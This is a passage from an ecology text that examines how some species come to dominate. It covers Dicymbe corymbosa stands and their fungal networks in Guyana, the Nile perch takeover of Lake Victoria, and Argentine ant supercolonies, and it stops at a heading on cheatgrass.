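Scarce or harsh soil does not seem to explain the *Dicymbe corymbosa* stands in Guyana's Pakaraima Mountains. *Common ectomycorrhizal networks may maintain monodominance in a tropical rain forest* (McGuire, 2007) found no apparent difference in soil or terrain between these stands and the mixed forest around them. *Dicymbe* makes up 70–90% of the canopy in these stands. *Ectomycorrhizal fungal community assembly on seedlings of a neotropical monodominant tree* (Delevich, 2019) reports that it also heavily dominates the seedlings and young trees, so the stands appear able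 to renew themselves.

Three traits may help *Dicymbe* dominate. One is resprouting, which it does even when its trunk is unbroken. Ter Steege and colleagues cite a suggestion that resprouting evolved in response to fungi that rot the heart of the trunk, since a tree with several stems can survive the loss of any one. They could not explain why more species in mature forest do not resprout if it is so useful.

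*Dicymbe* also produces most of its seed in occasional bursts. Henkel and Mayor (2019), in *Implications of a long‐term mast seeding cycle for climatic entrainment, seedling establishment*, followed seed production from 2003 to 2017 and recorded mass fruiting only in 2003 and 2016. Smaller crops came every three or four years, with none in between. Animals ate a larger proportion of the seeds in the small crops, as expected if a very large crop is more than they can eat. The 2016 crop replenished a dwindling stock of seedlings. Both mass fruitings followed dry seasons that El Niño had intensified, but two events are too few to establish what determines the timing.

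The third habit is the partnership with ectomycorrhizal fungi. Of 142 tree species that McGuire surveyed in the area, 139 partnered only with arbuscular fungi. As in *Gilbertiodendron* stands, adult trees might feed seedlings through shared fungi. The connection might also spare a seedling from having to support the fungi by itself.

McGuire tested whether the connection matters by planting *Dicymbe* seeds 1.5 metres from adult trees during the 2003 mass fruiting. Some grew in nylon mesh pots with 20-micrometre pores, which let fungal threads through but not roots. Others grew in pots with 0.45-micrometre pores, which also blocked the threads but let in water and dissolved nutrients. A third group grew in open soil that McGuire had dug up and put back. After a month, McGuire thinned the seedlings to 16 in each group and let them grow for a year.

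Seedlings with access to the fungal network had 47% greater survival than those without. Among the survivors, those with access also grew 73% more and had 55% more leaves. The fine-mesh group did significantly worse than both the coarse-mesh group (p = 0.037) and the open-soil group (p = 0.016). Survival was about the same in coarse mesh and open soil, so the pots themselves did little harm. But with only 16 seedlings in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

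Fungi had colonised nearly all the root tips of the surviving seedlings, even in fine mesh, so the fine-mesh seedlings didn't lack fungal partners. They may have suffered because they weren't connected to the wider network, or because the fungi that grew from spores inside their pots were less helpful. Delevich's results fit both explanations. Among seedlings from the 2016 crop, fungi had colonised the living and the recently dead to a similar extent, but the living tended to carry more kinds of fungus.

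A bigger weakness is the lack of a comparison species. McGuire planted seeds of *Eschweilera sagotiana*, an arbuscular tree, in the same kinds of pots, but animals removed or ate so many that too few remained to analyse. Without this comparison, the experiment cannot rule out that fine mesh harms seedlings of any species, for example by trapping water. McGuire considered this unlikely because water flows through the mesh quickly.

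A later experiment, described in *Soil fungal networks maintain local dominance of ectomycorrhizal trees*, filled this gap. It used similar pots to plant four ectomycorrhizal and four arbuscular species, each at a site where adults of its own species dominated. After four months, all four ectomycorrhizal species survived significantly better in coarse mesh than in fine mesh, while most of the arbuscular species survived about equally well in both. A general harmful effect of fine mesh is therefore a poor explanation for McGuire's result.

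Fungal networks do not seem to help every dominant ectomycorrhizal tree. *An ectomycorrhizal nitrogen economy facilitates monodominance* (2016) reports no evidence that *Oreomunnea* trees in Panama benefit from them. But nitrate and ammonium were three times as concentrated outside its stands as inside them. The fungi may help *Oreomunnea* by leaving less nitrogen for its neighbours, much as Hall and colleagues proposed for *Gilbertiodendron*. The evidence for a similar effect in Guyana is mixed. ter Steege and colleagues cite one study in which leaf litter decayed more slowly in *Dicymbe* stands than in mixed forest, and another that found no difference.

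### An advantage for a tree that is already common

McGuire also tagged 811 wild seedlings along six strips that began at the edges of *Dicymbe* stands. Three strips ran into the stands and three into mixed forest. After a year, 238 were still alive. In the mixed forest, seedlings were more likely to die the further they were from the last adult *Dicymbe*, but inside the stands, distance from the edge made no significant difference.

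This reverses the usual tropical pattern, in which seedlings do worst near their parents. The survey cannot separate the effect of the fungi from other differences between the two forests, but the result is what McGuire expected from the mesh experiment. A seedling far from any adult *Dicymbe* would have few trees of any species nearby with compatible fungi.

Such a network helps a common tree much more than a rare one. The same is probably true of mass fruiting, because a lone tree could not produce enough seed to overwhelm the animals that eat it. The network and mass fruiting could therefore maintain a *Dicymbe* stand without explaining how it began. When McGuire wrote, nobody had recorded a solitary *Dicymbe* in the mixed forest. This is consistent with a priority effect, but also with seeds landing only a few metres from the parent's crown. McGuire did not have repeated measurements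 of the stands' edges, like those from the Ituri, which would show whether *Dicymbe* is advancing or staying in place.

The network would also be less useful to *Dicymbe* if it supported competitors. McGuire describes a study in Cameroon in which seedlings of another ectomycorrhizal tree, *Paraberlinia bifoliolata*, survived better under adults of a different species than under adults of their own. *Paraberlinia* does not form single-species stands. The *Dicymbe* stands that Delevich studied contained no other ectomycorrhizal tree species that could share the benefit.

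### Which trees researchers study

Findings about ectomycorrhiza conflict partly because researchers choose which trees to study in different ways. Ter Steege and colleagues contrast their Amazon survey with a review by Corrales and colleagues, who found that most of the fully documented monodominant species have ectomycorrhizal partners. In the survey, only one of the 14 monodominant genera did. A list of well-studied monodominant trees depends on which trees have attracted attention, and it leaves out trees that don't dominate. Any trait the listed trees share can therefore look like a cause of dominance. To test a trait, researchers also have to count the trees that have it and remain scarce. In the Amazon plots, nine of the ten ectomycorrhizal genera never reached dominance.

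A broad survey can miss a real effect when the trait is rare. Several ectomycorrhizal trees, including species of *Aldina* and *Pakaraimaea*, dominate places in northern South America outside the survey's plots. If one more ectomycorrhizal genus had counted as monodominant, the probability of such an overlap by chance would have fallen from 16% to between 1% and 2%, and the link would have been statistically significant. The negative result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that the fungi help trees dominate, and the mesh experiments deserve more weight.

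The positive result for resprouting has the opposite problem, because it may partly reflect how closely botanists watched the dominant species. The result comes from only two genera, *Dicymbe* and *Spirotropis*, and botanists set up some of the plots specifically to study stands of *Dicymbe corymbosa* and *Spirotropis longifolia*. Ter Steege and colleagues had no reference work on which tropical trees resprout naturally, so they relied on observations made in the plots. Someone who studies a *Dicymbe* stand for years will notice that the trees resprout, but could easily miss the same habit in a species with one or two trees per hectare.

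## Nile perch in Lake Victoria

The Nile perch, *Lates niloticus*, is a large predatory fish that people released into Lake Victoria in the 1950s and 1960s. The dominant trees of the Congo Basin and the Amazon, by contrast, are native to their forests. Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania share the lake, which covers 68,800 square kilometres. Between 1979 and 1987, the perch replaced most of the native fish in trawl catches across the lake.

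Most of those native fish were haplochromine cichlids, small fish whose females carry their eggs and young in their mouths. They had evolved into hundreds of species within about 15,000 years, and *The Fish Fauna of Lake Victoria* reports more than 500 that live nowhere else. Some ate plankton or rotting matter, others insects or other fish. *Two new species of zooplanktivorous haplochromine cichlids from Lake Victoria, Tanzania* reports that an hour's trawl in the Mwanza Gulf, at the Tanzanian end of the lake, used to catch an average of 1,140 kg of cichlids. Such a haul included more than 100,000 plankton-eaters.

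### From release to boom

Uganda's Game and Fisheries Department wanted a predator that would eat the small cichlids and be more palatable to people. Pringle (2005) recounts in *Nile Perch in Lake Victoria* that scientists at a fisheries research station in Jinja objected. They argued that a large predator would have unpredictable effects on an ecosystem that had evolved without one, and might harm the established tilapia fishery. When fishermen brought in eight perch in 1960, the scientists accused the department of releasing the species illegally.

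Goudswaard (2006), in *Causes and effects of the Lake Victoria ecological revolution*, dates the first release of Nile perch to August 1954, at Jinja on the northern shore. Officials released 35 fish at Entebbe in 1962 and 339 young ones there in 1963, and eight more perch went into Kenya's Nyanza Gulf in 1963. Perch still seemed scarce in 1969–70, when a survey caught about 1 kg per hour of trawling in Kenya, half a kilogram in Uganda and almost none in Tanzania. Catches then surged, first in Kenya, next in Uganda and last in Tanzania's Mwanza Gulf.

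Goudswaard compiled catch rates from several trawl surveys. In this selection, each cell gives kilograms of cichlids per hour, then kilograms of perch:

| Year | Nyanza Gulf, Kenya | Uganda | Mwanza Gulf, Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 440 / 1 | 327 / under 1 | 548 / 0 |
| 1974 | 149 / 6 | no data | 1,376 / 0 |
| 1979 | 59 / 46 | no data | 1,182 / 1 |
| 1981 | 0 / 169 | 392 / 4 | 789 / 4 |
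| 1982 | 0 / 169 | 298 / 45 | 682 / 4 |
| 1983 | no data | 265 / 54 | 629 / 19 |
| 1984 | no data | 114 / 140 | 290 / 82 |
| 1985 | no data | 18 / 235 | 326 / 103 |
| 1986 | 9 / 273 | 0 / 80 | 93 / 174 |
| 1987 | no data | no data | 4 / 203 |

Boats and nets varied, so small differences in catch mean little. The switch in 1984 to a less powerful trawler with a smaller net in the Mwanza Gulf probably explains part of that year's drop in the cichlid catch, but it cannot explain why the perch catch quadrupled.

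### How many species disappeared

The best record of individual species comes from the Mwanza Gulf, where the Haplochromis Ecology Survey Team began monitoring a line of stations in the 1970s. The team originally caught more than 123 cichlid species there, and about 80 were missing from catches after 1986. Cichlids almost vanished from the deeper water. Some survived near the shore, where perch were scarcer, but many species disappeared there too. In 1992 the team extrapolated from the gulf to the whole lake and estimated that about 200 of more than 300 species had disappeared or were in danger of extinction.

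*Testing alternative hypotheses for the decline of cichlid fish in Lake Victoria* (Ngoepe, Merz and colleagues, 2024) also gives a loss of approximately 200 species, but this is 40% of the total rather than about two-thirds, mainly because biologists had recognised more species by then. *Strong species structure but weak geographical structure in demersal Lake Victoria cichlids* gives a loss of about 40% for the Mwanza Gulf, well below the share that had gone missing from the early catches there.

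None of these figures counts extinctions directly. A trawl can miss a rare fish, especially one that lives among rocks, and some species that researchers had presumed extinct later reappeared. Other species may have died out before anyone noticed them. More than half of the lake's cichlids still lack a formal description, and one of the plankton-eaters in *Two new species* is known only from catches made in a single gulf in 1985 and 1986.

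### How a predator eliminates its prey

Nile perch took over mainly through predation, one of the four routes to dominance. The competition equations describe this takeover badly because they assume that each species harms the other by using resources both need, and most cichlids did not eat what adult perch ate. Even the most efficient plankton-feeding cichlid in the lake could have died out, because feeding efficiently did not protect it from perch. The fish-eating cichlids did compete with perch for prey, but perch ate them too.

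A predator that depends on one prey species tends to run short of food before it has caught the last of them. Its numbers then fall, which may give the survivors a chance to recover. If the predator has other food, this brake fails. For a prey species too scarce to be crowded, the simplest equation is

dN/dt = (r − aP) × N

Here N is the number of prey, r is their growth rate without predators, P is the density of predators, and a is the death rate that each unit of predator density adds. The prey decline whenever aP is greater than r, however few remain.

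Suppose, for illustration, that a cichlid has an r of 1 per year and that each tonne of perch per square kilometre adds 0.1 to its yearly death rate. With 14 tonnes of perch per square kilometre, the cichlid population halves about every 21 months. It can recover only if perch fall below 10 tonnes per square kilometre. If the perch ate nothing else, starvation would eventually reduce them to that level, although they might eat all the cichlids first, as *Didinium* ate all the *Paramecium* in Gause's tubes. If the perch have plenty of other food, they stay at 14 tonnes and the cichlid dies out.

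Perch in Lake Victoria had plenty of other food. While cichlids remained, the more common species could support enough perch to eliminate the rarer ones, which is the shared-predator effect that Chesson described. After the cichlids collapsed, a freshwater shrimp and a small native fish called dagaa multiplied, and perch ate both. Perch also ate their own young, which lets large perch live indirectly on the shrimp and other prey that small perch catch.

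Perch do not overwhelm cichlids everywhere. Four relatives of the Nile perch live in Lake Tanganyika alongside many cichlid species that evolved with them. Nile perch are native to Lakes Albert, Turkana and Chad, where they occur only at low densities. Lake Victoria's cichlids had not evolved with a large predator of this kind, which may be why they were so vulnerable, although differences in habitat could also matter.

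### The 25-year delay

Researchers long looked for an event in the late 1970s that set off the boom. In *Was Lates Late?*, Downing, Galic and colleagues (2013) asked whether the boom needed a trigger. They modelled the perch population with logistic growth, which is the competition equation without the competitor. Their model started in 1954 with four perch, each 20 cm long and together weighing 390 grams. The growth rate was 0.73 per year, so the population at first doubled about every 11 months, and the carrying capacity was 963,200 tonnes.

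The model population passes 5% of carrying capacity in 1979, the year the boom began in Kenya, and 95% in 1987. Nothing special happens in the model in 1979, because the population has been doubling all along. It needs about 27 doublings to reach 5%, and for most of that time it is too small to notice. After 15 years, the lake holds about 22 tonnes of perch, or 0.002% of what it can support. The official releases hardly matter, because by 1963 the descendants of the first four fish already outweigh them twentyfold.

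Alternatively, cichlids may have held the perch back. Goudswaard proposed that cichlids ate young perch and competed with them for food, so few young perch survived while cichlids were abundant. Before 1985, almost all the perch in the Mwanza Gulf were adults or nearly so, and had apparently hatched elsewhere. Perch shorter than 10 cm first appeared there in 1985. On this account, the cichlids had a priority effect in their favour until large perch swam in and reduced their numbers, which allowed young perch to survive.

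Downing and colleagues found that such an effect would have delayed the boom. In their model, cutting early growth by 20% postpones the boom from 1979 to about 1985, and halving it postpones the boom until after 2000. They concluded that the lake-wide boom needed no trigger, but allowed that cichlids might have held perch back locally. That would help explain why the boom began in Kenya although the first releases were in Uganda.

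The match in dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model fits the Kenyan catches poorly. At 0.73 per year, a population grows almost fortyfold in five years. The perch catch in the Nyanza Gulf rose about sixfold from 1969 to 1974 and eightfold from 1974 to 1979, roughly half the modelled growth rate. Some perch may have left the gulf, and changes in boats and nets may have distorted the trend. Even so, the catches are consistent with something having slowed the perch population's growth in the 1970s.

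On either account, perch rose from a few hundred released fish at most to dominate the lake. They could increase when rare, though they did so faster in some places than in others.

### The dispute over cause

The fisheries biologist Brian Marshall argued in 2018 that the perch destroyed the cichlids. Paul van Zwieten and colleagues had argued in 2016 that changes in the lake's environment and in how many young fish survived better explain both the cichlids' decline and the perch's rise. In their view, nutrient pollution and falling oxygen came first, weakened the cichlids and let the perch expand.

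The two accounts predict different timing. If perch were the cause, cichlids should have stayed abundant in each part of the lake until perch became numerous there, then collapsed. If the environment was the cause, cichlids should have declined while perch were still scarce, and perch should have surged afterwards.

Catches in Uganda fit the first prediction. The cichlid catch was higher in 1981 than in 1969, then fell from 392 kg an hour to 18 in four years as the perch catch rose from 4 to 235. Catches in Kenya fit the second prediction better. Cichlids in the Nyanza Gulf had declined by two-thirds by 1974, when trawlers were catching only 6 kg of perch an hour. But Goudswaard suspected overfishing there, so the early decline alone doesn't show that pollution was the cause.

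Cichlids in the Mwanza Gulf seem to have declined in two stages. Between 1979 and 1982, the cichlid catch fell by about 40% while the perch catch never exceeded 4 kg an hour. Trawlers had been fishing for cichlids there since 1973, and the largest species, mostly fish-eaters, had disappeared from catches by 1980. In the second stage, from 1983 to 1987, the cichlid catch fell from 629 kg an hour to 4 as the perch catch rose from 19 to 203. Commercial trawling for cichlids stopped in 1986, but the collapse continued.

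Trawl records begin too late to show what the lake was like before people changed it, so Ngoepe and colleagues studied fossil teeth in two mud cores from the Mwanza Gulf, covering about 200 years. In the core from nearer the shore, haplochromine teeth became more common until about 1954, then declined. Perch were scarce in the gulf until the 1980s, so they cannot have started that decline. Fishing is also an unlikely cause, because the mesh of early nets was too wide to hold small cichlids. Ngoepe and colleagues concluded that nutrient pollution, already measurable by about 1920, started the decline and that perch may have accelerated it.

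The second core fits this explanation less well. Its haplochromine teeth decline from the early 1800s, about a century before the measurable pollution, and the trend accounts for only 16% of the variation between slices. The evidence is also sparse, since the two cores held 635 fish teeth, an average of about 11 per slice, and both came from one gulf.

The teeth can be identified only as haplochromine, not by species, so they can show a decline in numbers but cannot date any extinction. After a quarter-century of the decline recorded in the nearshore core, the survey team was still catching more than 123 species in the gulf. About 80 of them went missing within a few years of the perch boom. The speed of these losses and the Ugandan catches make perch the most likely direct cause of most disappearances in the 1980s, though pollution and fishing may well have reduced cichlid numbers in some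 areas and helped young perch survive.

Low oxygen could have occurred at the same time and is harder to rule out as a cause, because the perch invasion may have caused part of the pollution. Some researchers suggest that when perch reduced the total mass of fish, phosphorus that had been held in fish bodies became available to feed algae.

### What came back

Perch declined during the 1990s under heavy fishing, and some cichlids became common again. *Biodiversity and Fishery Sustainability in the Lake Victoria Basin* describes the return of native species, including some that researchers had thought extinct, and suggests that heavy fishing of perch may increase diversity. In the Mwanza Gulf, species that eat plankton or rotting matter recovered better than most other groups.

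The recovery also suggests that pollution alone had not kept these cichlids scarce. The human population of Mwanza doubled between 1975 and 2015, so pollution did not go away, and catching perch should not have brought the cichlids back if pollution were the only cause. This argument covers only the species that returned, which may be the ones that cope best with murky water and little oxygen.

The genomes of surviving cichlids provide independent evidence of population declines. Imamoto, Nakamura and colleagues (2024), in *Severe Bottleneck Impacted the Genomic Structure of Egg-Eating Cichlids in Lake Victoria*, estimated the past population sizes of seven cichlid species from the lake. Each generation shuffles the DNA on a chromosome, so the stretches that individuals still share indicate how small the population was and when. The fish were sampled mostly in 2018. In four species, numbers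 began to fall 30 to 40 generations before sampling and recovered 10 to 20 generations before it. At one generation per year, the declines began between about 1978 and 1988, which matches the perch boom. Low oxygen at the same time could have produced the same genetic pattern.

Of the four species, an egg-eating cichlid nicknamed "matumbi hunter" came closest to extinction. Its effective population size fell from about 293,000 to about 90 in ten generations. This figure measures how fast a population loses genetic diversity and is usually well below the number of living animals. The species is numerous again but has only about half the genetic diversity of the other three. It also seems to have moved. Surveys in 1991–96 found it only around one island in the middle of the gulf, but in 2004–05 researchers found it at several places further north and not at the island.

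The other three species had no such collapse in the 1980s, and Imamoto and colleagues could not find a shared habitat or body form that explained which species suffered. Their sample also leaves out the worst-hit species, which have no living members to sequence.

Dagaa survived the boom and multiplied, but females in the Mwanza Gulf matured younger and smaller in 1987–88 than in 1983, and produced fewer eggs. Heavy predation and heavy fishing can both favour fish that breed young, before they are eaten or caught. *Life history change in response to fishing and an introduced predator* points out that in the Mwanza Gulf, dagaa began maturing at a smaller size about a decade earlier than in Uganda's Napoleon Gulf, and the dagaa fishery also developed about a decade earlier. Perch may therefore not be the main cause.

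Perch remain abundant enough to be Tanzania's leading fish export (Takwa, 2026, *Lake Victoria fisheries project unveiled*). In July 2026, Tanzania and Japan announced a five-year programme to monitor the lake's fish, partly by collecting DNA they shed into the water. This might reveal cichlids that trawls miss, although it can be hard to use small fragments of DNA to tell apart species that evolved so recently.

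## Argentine ant supercolonies

The Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, is about two millimetres long and comes from the floodplains of the Paraná and Paraguay rivers in South America. Since the late nineteenth century, people have accidentally carried it to other continents and many islands, mostly by ship. It displaces other ants mainly by outnumbering them, whereas Nile perch took over Lake Victoria by eating the other fish. It reaches such numbers partly because, in much of its new range, ants from nests hundreds of kilometres apart don't fight, so the dominant type is a collective of many nests.

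### How ants tell nestmates from strangers

Ants are coated in chemicals called hydrocarbons, and the mixture differs from colony to colony. Ants typically use these chemicals to distinguish nestmates from outsiders (Schmidt, d'Ettorre and Pedersen, 2010, *Low levels of nestmate discrimination despite high genetic differentiation*). A worker will often attack an ant that has a different mixture.

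Ant colonies of the same species have good reason to fight because they need the same food and nest sites. In most ant species, a colony is also a family, and its workers pass on their genes mainly by helping relatives reproduce. Food lost to a neighboring colony therefore helps another family reproduce instead of their own.

Argentine ants from different nests often fight in Argentina but rarely in California or Chile, where the species is invasive. Suarez, Tsutsui and colleagues (1999), in *Behavioral and genetic differentiation between native and introduced populations of the Argentine ant*, put one worker from each of two nests into a glass vial and watched for five minutes, repeating the test several times for each pair of nests. Workers fought in 9 of 12 pairings from Argentina, 1 of 15 from California and none of 7 from Chile. Distance between nests does not explain the difference,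 since the pairs covered a similar range in all three regions, up to 66 km in Argentina and 110 km in Chile.

### One colony on several continents

A supercolony is a colony with so many nests that ants in distant ones cannot cooperate directly, yet there is no aggression within it. Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002), in *Evolution of supercolonies*, mapped two Argentine ant supercolonies in southern Europe. They collected about 5,000 workers from each of 33 sites along 6,004 km of coast, from Italy to the Atlantic side of Spain, and put workers together in pairs for ten minutes. In 98% of 1,151 trials, the ants either fought hard or showed no hostility.

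Three sites in eastern Spain belonged to one supercolony, the Catalonian, and the rest belonged to the main one. Workers from the same supercolony never fought, however far apart their nests were. Encounters between workers from different supercolonies were fatal in 235 of 241 trials.

Nests might have smelled alike because their ants ate similar food, so Giraud and colleagues kept colonies in the laboratory under similar conditions for 18 months and then repeated the tests. Argentine ant workers live for 11 months at most, so every ant in the new tests had grown up in the laboratory. Workers from different supercolonies still killed each other every time, and workers from the same supercolony still did not harm each other, so the difference in smell between supercolonies must be largely inherited.

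The main supercolony extends well beyond Europe. Van Wilgenburg, Torres and Tsutsui (2010), in *The global expansion of a single ant supercolony*, tested workers from California's largest supercolony against workers from elsewhere:

| Opponent of the main Californian supercolony | Aggressive trials |
|---|---|
| Japan | 0 of 50 |
| Europe (main supercolony) | 0 of 50 |
| New Zealand | 0 of 50 |
| Hawaii, first supercolony | 0 of 20 |
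| Australia | 4 of 50 |
| South Africa | 20 of 50 |
| Hawaii, second supercolony | 31 of 40 |
| California, a smaller supercolony | 42 of 50 |

The populations that tolerated one another had similar surface chemicals, and those with more different chemical mixtures were more aggressive toward each other. Many of these populations had been established for more than a century. *Pathogen evasion of social immunity* used ants collected from the main European supercolony in Spain in 2022.

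### Why distant nests do not fight

One explanation is a genetic bottleneck, the loss of variety that occurs when a few individuals found a population. If a handful of ants founded the Californian population, they would have brought few versions of the genes that affect scent, and their descendants would smell much alike. Suarez and colleagues found 17 gene variants at three stretches of DNA in Argentina and only 8 in California, although they sampled more Californian ants. In 2000, Neil Tsutsui and colleagues extended the comparison to sites from San Diego to Ukiah, about 160 km north of San Francisco. *Success of Introduced Argentine Ants Tied to Reduced Genetic Variation* (McDonald, 2000) reports that they found twice as much genetic diversity in the native ants. Tsutsui's team concluded that the bottleneck had produced the Californian supercolony.

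The European ants fit this explanation poorly. Giraud and colleagues found only 28% fewer gene variants in them than in a native population, and estimated from simulations that at least 6 to 13 mated queens must have arrived. That bottleneck seems too mild to erase most differences in scent. The European ants can also still recognise strangers, as their lethal fights across the supercolony boundary show.

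Giraud's group proposed that selection removed the rare scents instead. Introduced ants escape many of their parasites and competitors, so their nests become crowded and workers often meet ants from other colonies. A colony with a rare scent fights nearly all its neighbours, while one with the most common scent fights less and grows faster. Rare scents therefore disappear, but the rest of the genome stays varied. The group reported that nests within the main supercolony were no more hostile to each other when their DNA differed more. This shows that the lack of fighting doesn't depend on overall genetic similarity. But it is weak evidence that selection was the cause, because ants within the supercolony never fought, which left hardly any hostility to compare.

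Both explanations assume that the ants' social organisation changed after they left South America. Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues (2006), in *Native supercolonies of unrelated individuals in the invasive Argentine ant*, found that it probably hadn't. They sampled nests along lines through four native populations and used DNA to sort the nests into groups. Ants never fought in the 14 pairs of nests from the same group, but fought in more than 71% of the 21 pairs from different groups. These groups were also supercolonies, but only 25 to 500 metres across, and nests of different supercolonies could be as little as 13 metres apart. The fights that Suarez and colleagues saw in Argentina were therefore probably between small supercolonies. In the Suarez tests, nests more than 500 metres apart always fought.

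An introduced supercolony may be a piece of a native one that grew enormously. Later genetic work supports this. *The worldwide expansion of the Argentine ant* reports that each introduced supercolony seems to come from a single source supercolony. It also reports that introduced supercolonies have less genetic diversity on average than native ones, though the two ranges overlap widely. *Divide and conquer* attributes Europe's two supercolonies to two separate introductions. A bottleneck may still have limited how many scents reached each region, and selection may have removed some since, but neither was needed to create supercolonies.

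*The diminutive supercolony* (Buczkowski, Vargo and Silverman, 2004) compared Argentine ants from 16 sites in California and 16 in the south-eastern United States. The south-eastern ants had 47 gene variants and the Californian ants had 23. Ants from different sites fought in 85.8% of encounters in the Southeast and in none in California. Every Californian variant also occurred in the Southeast, so California's ants probably came from there. Ships seem to have brought several colonies to the Southeast, which still fight each other, while perhaps only one introduction to California succeeded.

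### In what sense a supercolony is one unit

Workers and queens move freely between neighbouring nests of a supercolony, and its ants accept one another even when brought together from opposite ends of its range. Because of this shared recognition, Moffett (2012) describes the invasive supercolonies as the largest recorded societies of multicellular organisms, and suggests that California's largest might contain a trillion ants.

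A supercolony has no central decision-maker, so it is not a singleton. No queen or nest directs the others, and a nest in Portugal cannot send workers to defend one in Italy. Each group of ants responds to local conditions, and the groups form one supercolony because their members don't attack each other.

Members of a supercolony are also not clones, or even close relatives. Giraud and colleagues found considerable genetic differences between sites in the main European supercolony. Pedersen and colleagues found that workers from the same nest were, on average, no more closely related than random members of their supercolony. In five populations they studied in detail, the ants in a typical nest were as genetically varied as the offspring of about 81 unrelated queens, although the true figure could be much higher.

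Cooperation within Argentine ant supercolonies is hard to explain. Natural selection can favour workers that give up reproduction if their work benefits relatives, but these workers raise young that are effectively unrelated to them. A mutation that made ants take more than their share could therefore spread inside a supercolony even while weakening it.

Competition between supercolonies may limit the spread of such mutations in Argentina, because a supercolony full of selfish ants should be outcompeted by its neighbours. Supercolonies there turn over fast enough for this to matter. Vogel, Pedersen and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamics and Genetic Structure of Argentine Ant Supercolonies in Their Native Range*, compared supercolonies sampled in 1999 and 2005 and found that about a third were replaced every year. A supercolony that fills most of a coastline has few neighbours, so competition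 should limit selfish mutations much less. Even so, van Wilgenburg and colleagues found that the largest supercolonies had hardly diverged in scent or behaviour after a century or more.

### From tolerance to local dominance

Ants that don't fight their neighbours lose fewer workers and put less effort into defending borders. Giraud and colleagues cite experiments in which Argentine ant colonies with peaceful neighbours grew larger than colonies with hostile ones.

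Large numbers help the ants both find food and hold it. A supercolony's many scattered nests put scouts close to any new food, and reinforcements nearby can arrive in force and drive other species away. An ant species that finds food quickly often loses it to one with more fighters, but a dense supercolony can be good at both finding food and defending it. Buczkowski and colleagues, citing Kathleen Human and Deborah Gordon's 1996 study and later work by David Holway, suggest that this gives Argentine ants their advantage over native species. In Chesson's model, it would raise κ, the measure of competitive ability.

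Native ants decline where Argentine ants are dense. Pedersen and colleagues studied six introduced populations, and in all of them Argentine ants had replaced most of the native ants. Suarez and colleagues cite many researchers, including Human and Gordon, who found few native ants on invaded ground. A 2002 review by Holway and colleagues, cited by van Wilgenburg's group, describes the Argentine ant as able to outcompete many native species. McDonald reports that many of the ants displaced in California are ten times larger than the invader, so size offers little protection. The coastal horned lizard, which eats these larger ants, had declined by half in recent years. The native ants that persist in California include some that have less contact with Argentine ants, such as tiny species that forage underground and the winter ant, *Prenolepis imparis*, which is active in cooler weather.

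Most of this evidence comes from comparing invaded ground with uninvaded ground. Researchers cannot ethically release the ants somewhere new, as *Impact of the Invasive Argentine Ant in Citrus Agroecosystems* points out, so they cannot rule out that invaded places had fewer native ants to begin with. Suarez and colleagues reduced this problem in California by running lines of traps across the advancing edge of the invasion, where invaded and uninvaded ground lie close together.

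Internal peace is not enough to make a supercolony dominant, because native supercolonies are peaceful too. At Otamendi, a reserve near Buenos Aires, Suarez and colleagues found 32 ant species, including the Argentine ant. Even inside the city they found 18. Yet Pedersen's group found very dense, dominant populations of Argentine ants in parts of Argentina where the species is not native. To dominate, the ants seem to need both internal peace and an escape from whatever limits them in their native range, which probably includes rival supercolonies of their own species.

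One supercolony is the largest on every continent or island where van Wilgenburg and colleagues identified it. It may dominate because its workers fight better. Workers from California's largest supercolony are more likely to start a fight, and to survive it, than workers from the state's four smaller ones. Or it may have benefited from a priority effect, arriving first in many places and then supplying the stowaways that founded new populations. Both explanations could be true, and the evidence doesn't yet distinguish between them.

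### Where the spread stops

The Argentine ant can dominate a region as a species while its supercolonies fight each other along their borders. Jaquiery (2005) examined the contact zone between the two European supercolonies, where some opposing nests were less than 30 metres apart. None of the 332 ants tested had mixed ancestry. *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva* explains that workers at such borders attack the other side's males and queens as well as its workers, which prevents interbreeding. Two supercolonies also meet in South Africa's Western Cape.

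Climate and stronger competitors also limit Argentine ants. In the south-eastern United States, Buczkowski's group found them almost entirely in urban patches smaller than 2,500 square metres. The group suggested that cold winters, competition from the red imported fire ant, or both could explain this. Fighting between the Argentine ant colonies could also have kept the colonies small, and the comparison with California cannot separate these causes.

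Dry ground also stops the ants from spreading. Schulze-Sylvester, Corronca and Paris (2018), in *Growing Industries, Growing Invasions*, surveyed vineyards around Cafayate, a town in the Argentine Andes where the climate is too dry for the species. Irrigation let the ants live in the vineyards, but the surrounding dry shrubland had confined them to a small area.

### The decline in New Zealand

Argentine ants were first found in New Zealand in 1990, in Auckland, and spread widely. In a study published online in 2011, Meghan Cooling and colleagues revisited 150 sites where the species had been recorded. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* reports their finding that 40% of the populations had disappeared, typically after 10 to 18 years. Many others had shrunk from numerous nests over several hectares to one or two nests.

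Scientists at the research institute Landcare Research disputed this. In the institute's *Invasive ants not dying out, just moving on* (2011), Darren Ward argued that nests often move, that pest control had removed some of them, and that existing methods had only a 50–60% chance of finding the ants. A survey with that success rate would miss 40–50% of surviving populations, so it could report a 40% loss even if none had died out.

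Missed nests are a weaker explanation for why the populations that surveyors did find had shrunk so much. The decline was probably real at many sites, but pest control may have caused some of it, and the 40% figure is unreliable. Confirming that a population has gone takes a lot of work. *Using spatially explicit surveillance models to provide confidence in the eradication of an invasive ant* (Ward, Anderson and Barron, 2016) drew on four surveys and three detection methods to reach a 96% probability that a control programme had cleared an offshore island.

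The cause of the decline is also uncertain. According to Science Media Centre's *Invader ants don’t last in New Zealand*, Cooling's team suspected a disease, which could spread easily among such genetically similar ants. *Evolution of prudent predation* suggests that depleted prey may be a cause, citing a study in which Argentine ants ate the most animal prey at the front of an invasion, then shifted towards foods lower in the food chain the longer they occupied a site. Climate may affect the timing, because populations lasted longer in warmer parts of New Zealand.

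Other ants appeared to recover after large Argentine ant populations collapsed, according to Live Science's *Invasive Ants Wave White Flag in New Zealand*. These were "resident" ants, which can include earlier arrivals as well as natives, so the recovery does not prove that the original community returned, though it suggests that some displaced species had survived at low numbers or nearby. Residents may recover even if some Argentine ants remain, since Cooling, Sim and Lester (2015) note in *Density-Dependent effects of an invasive ant on a ground-dwelling arthropod community* that Argentine ants commonly displace residents where they are abundant.

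## Cheatgrass, and how often introduced plants eliminate natives

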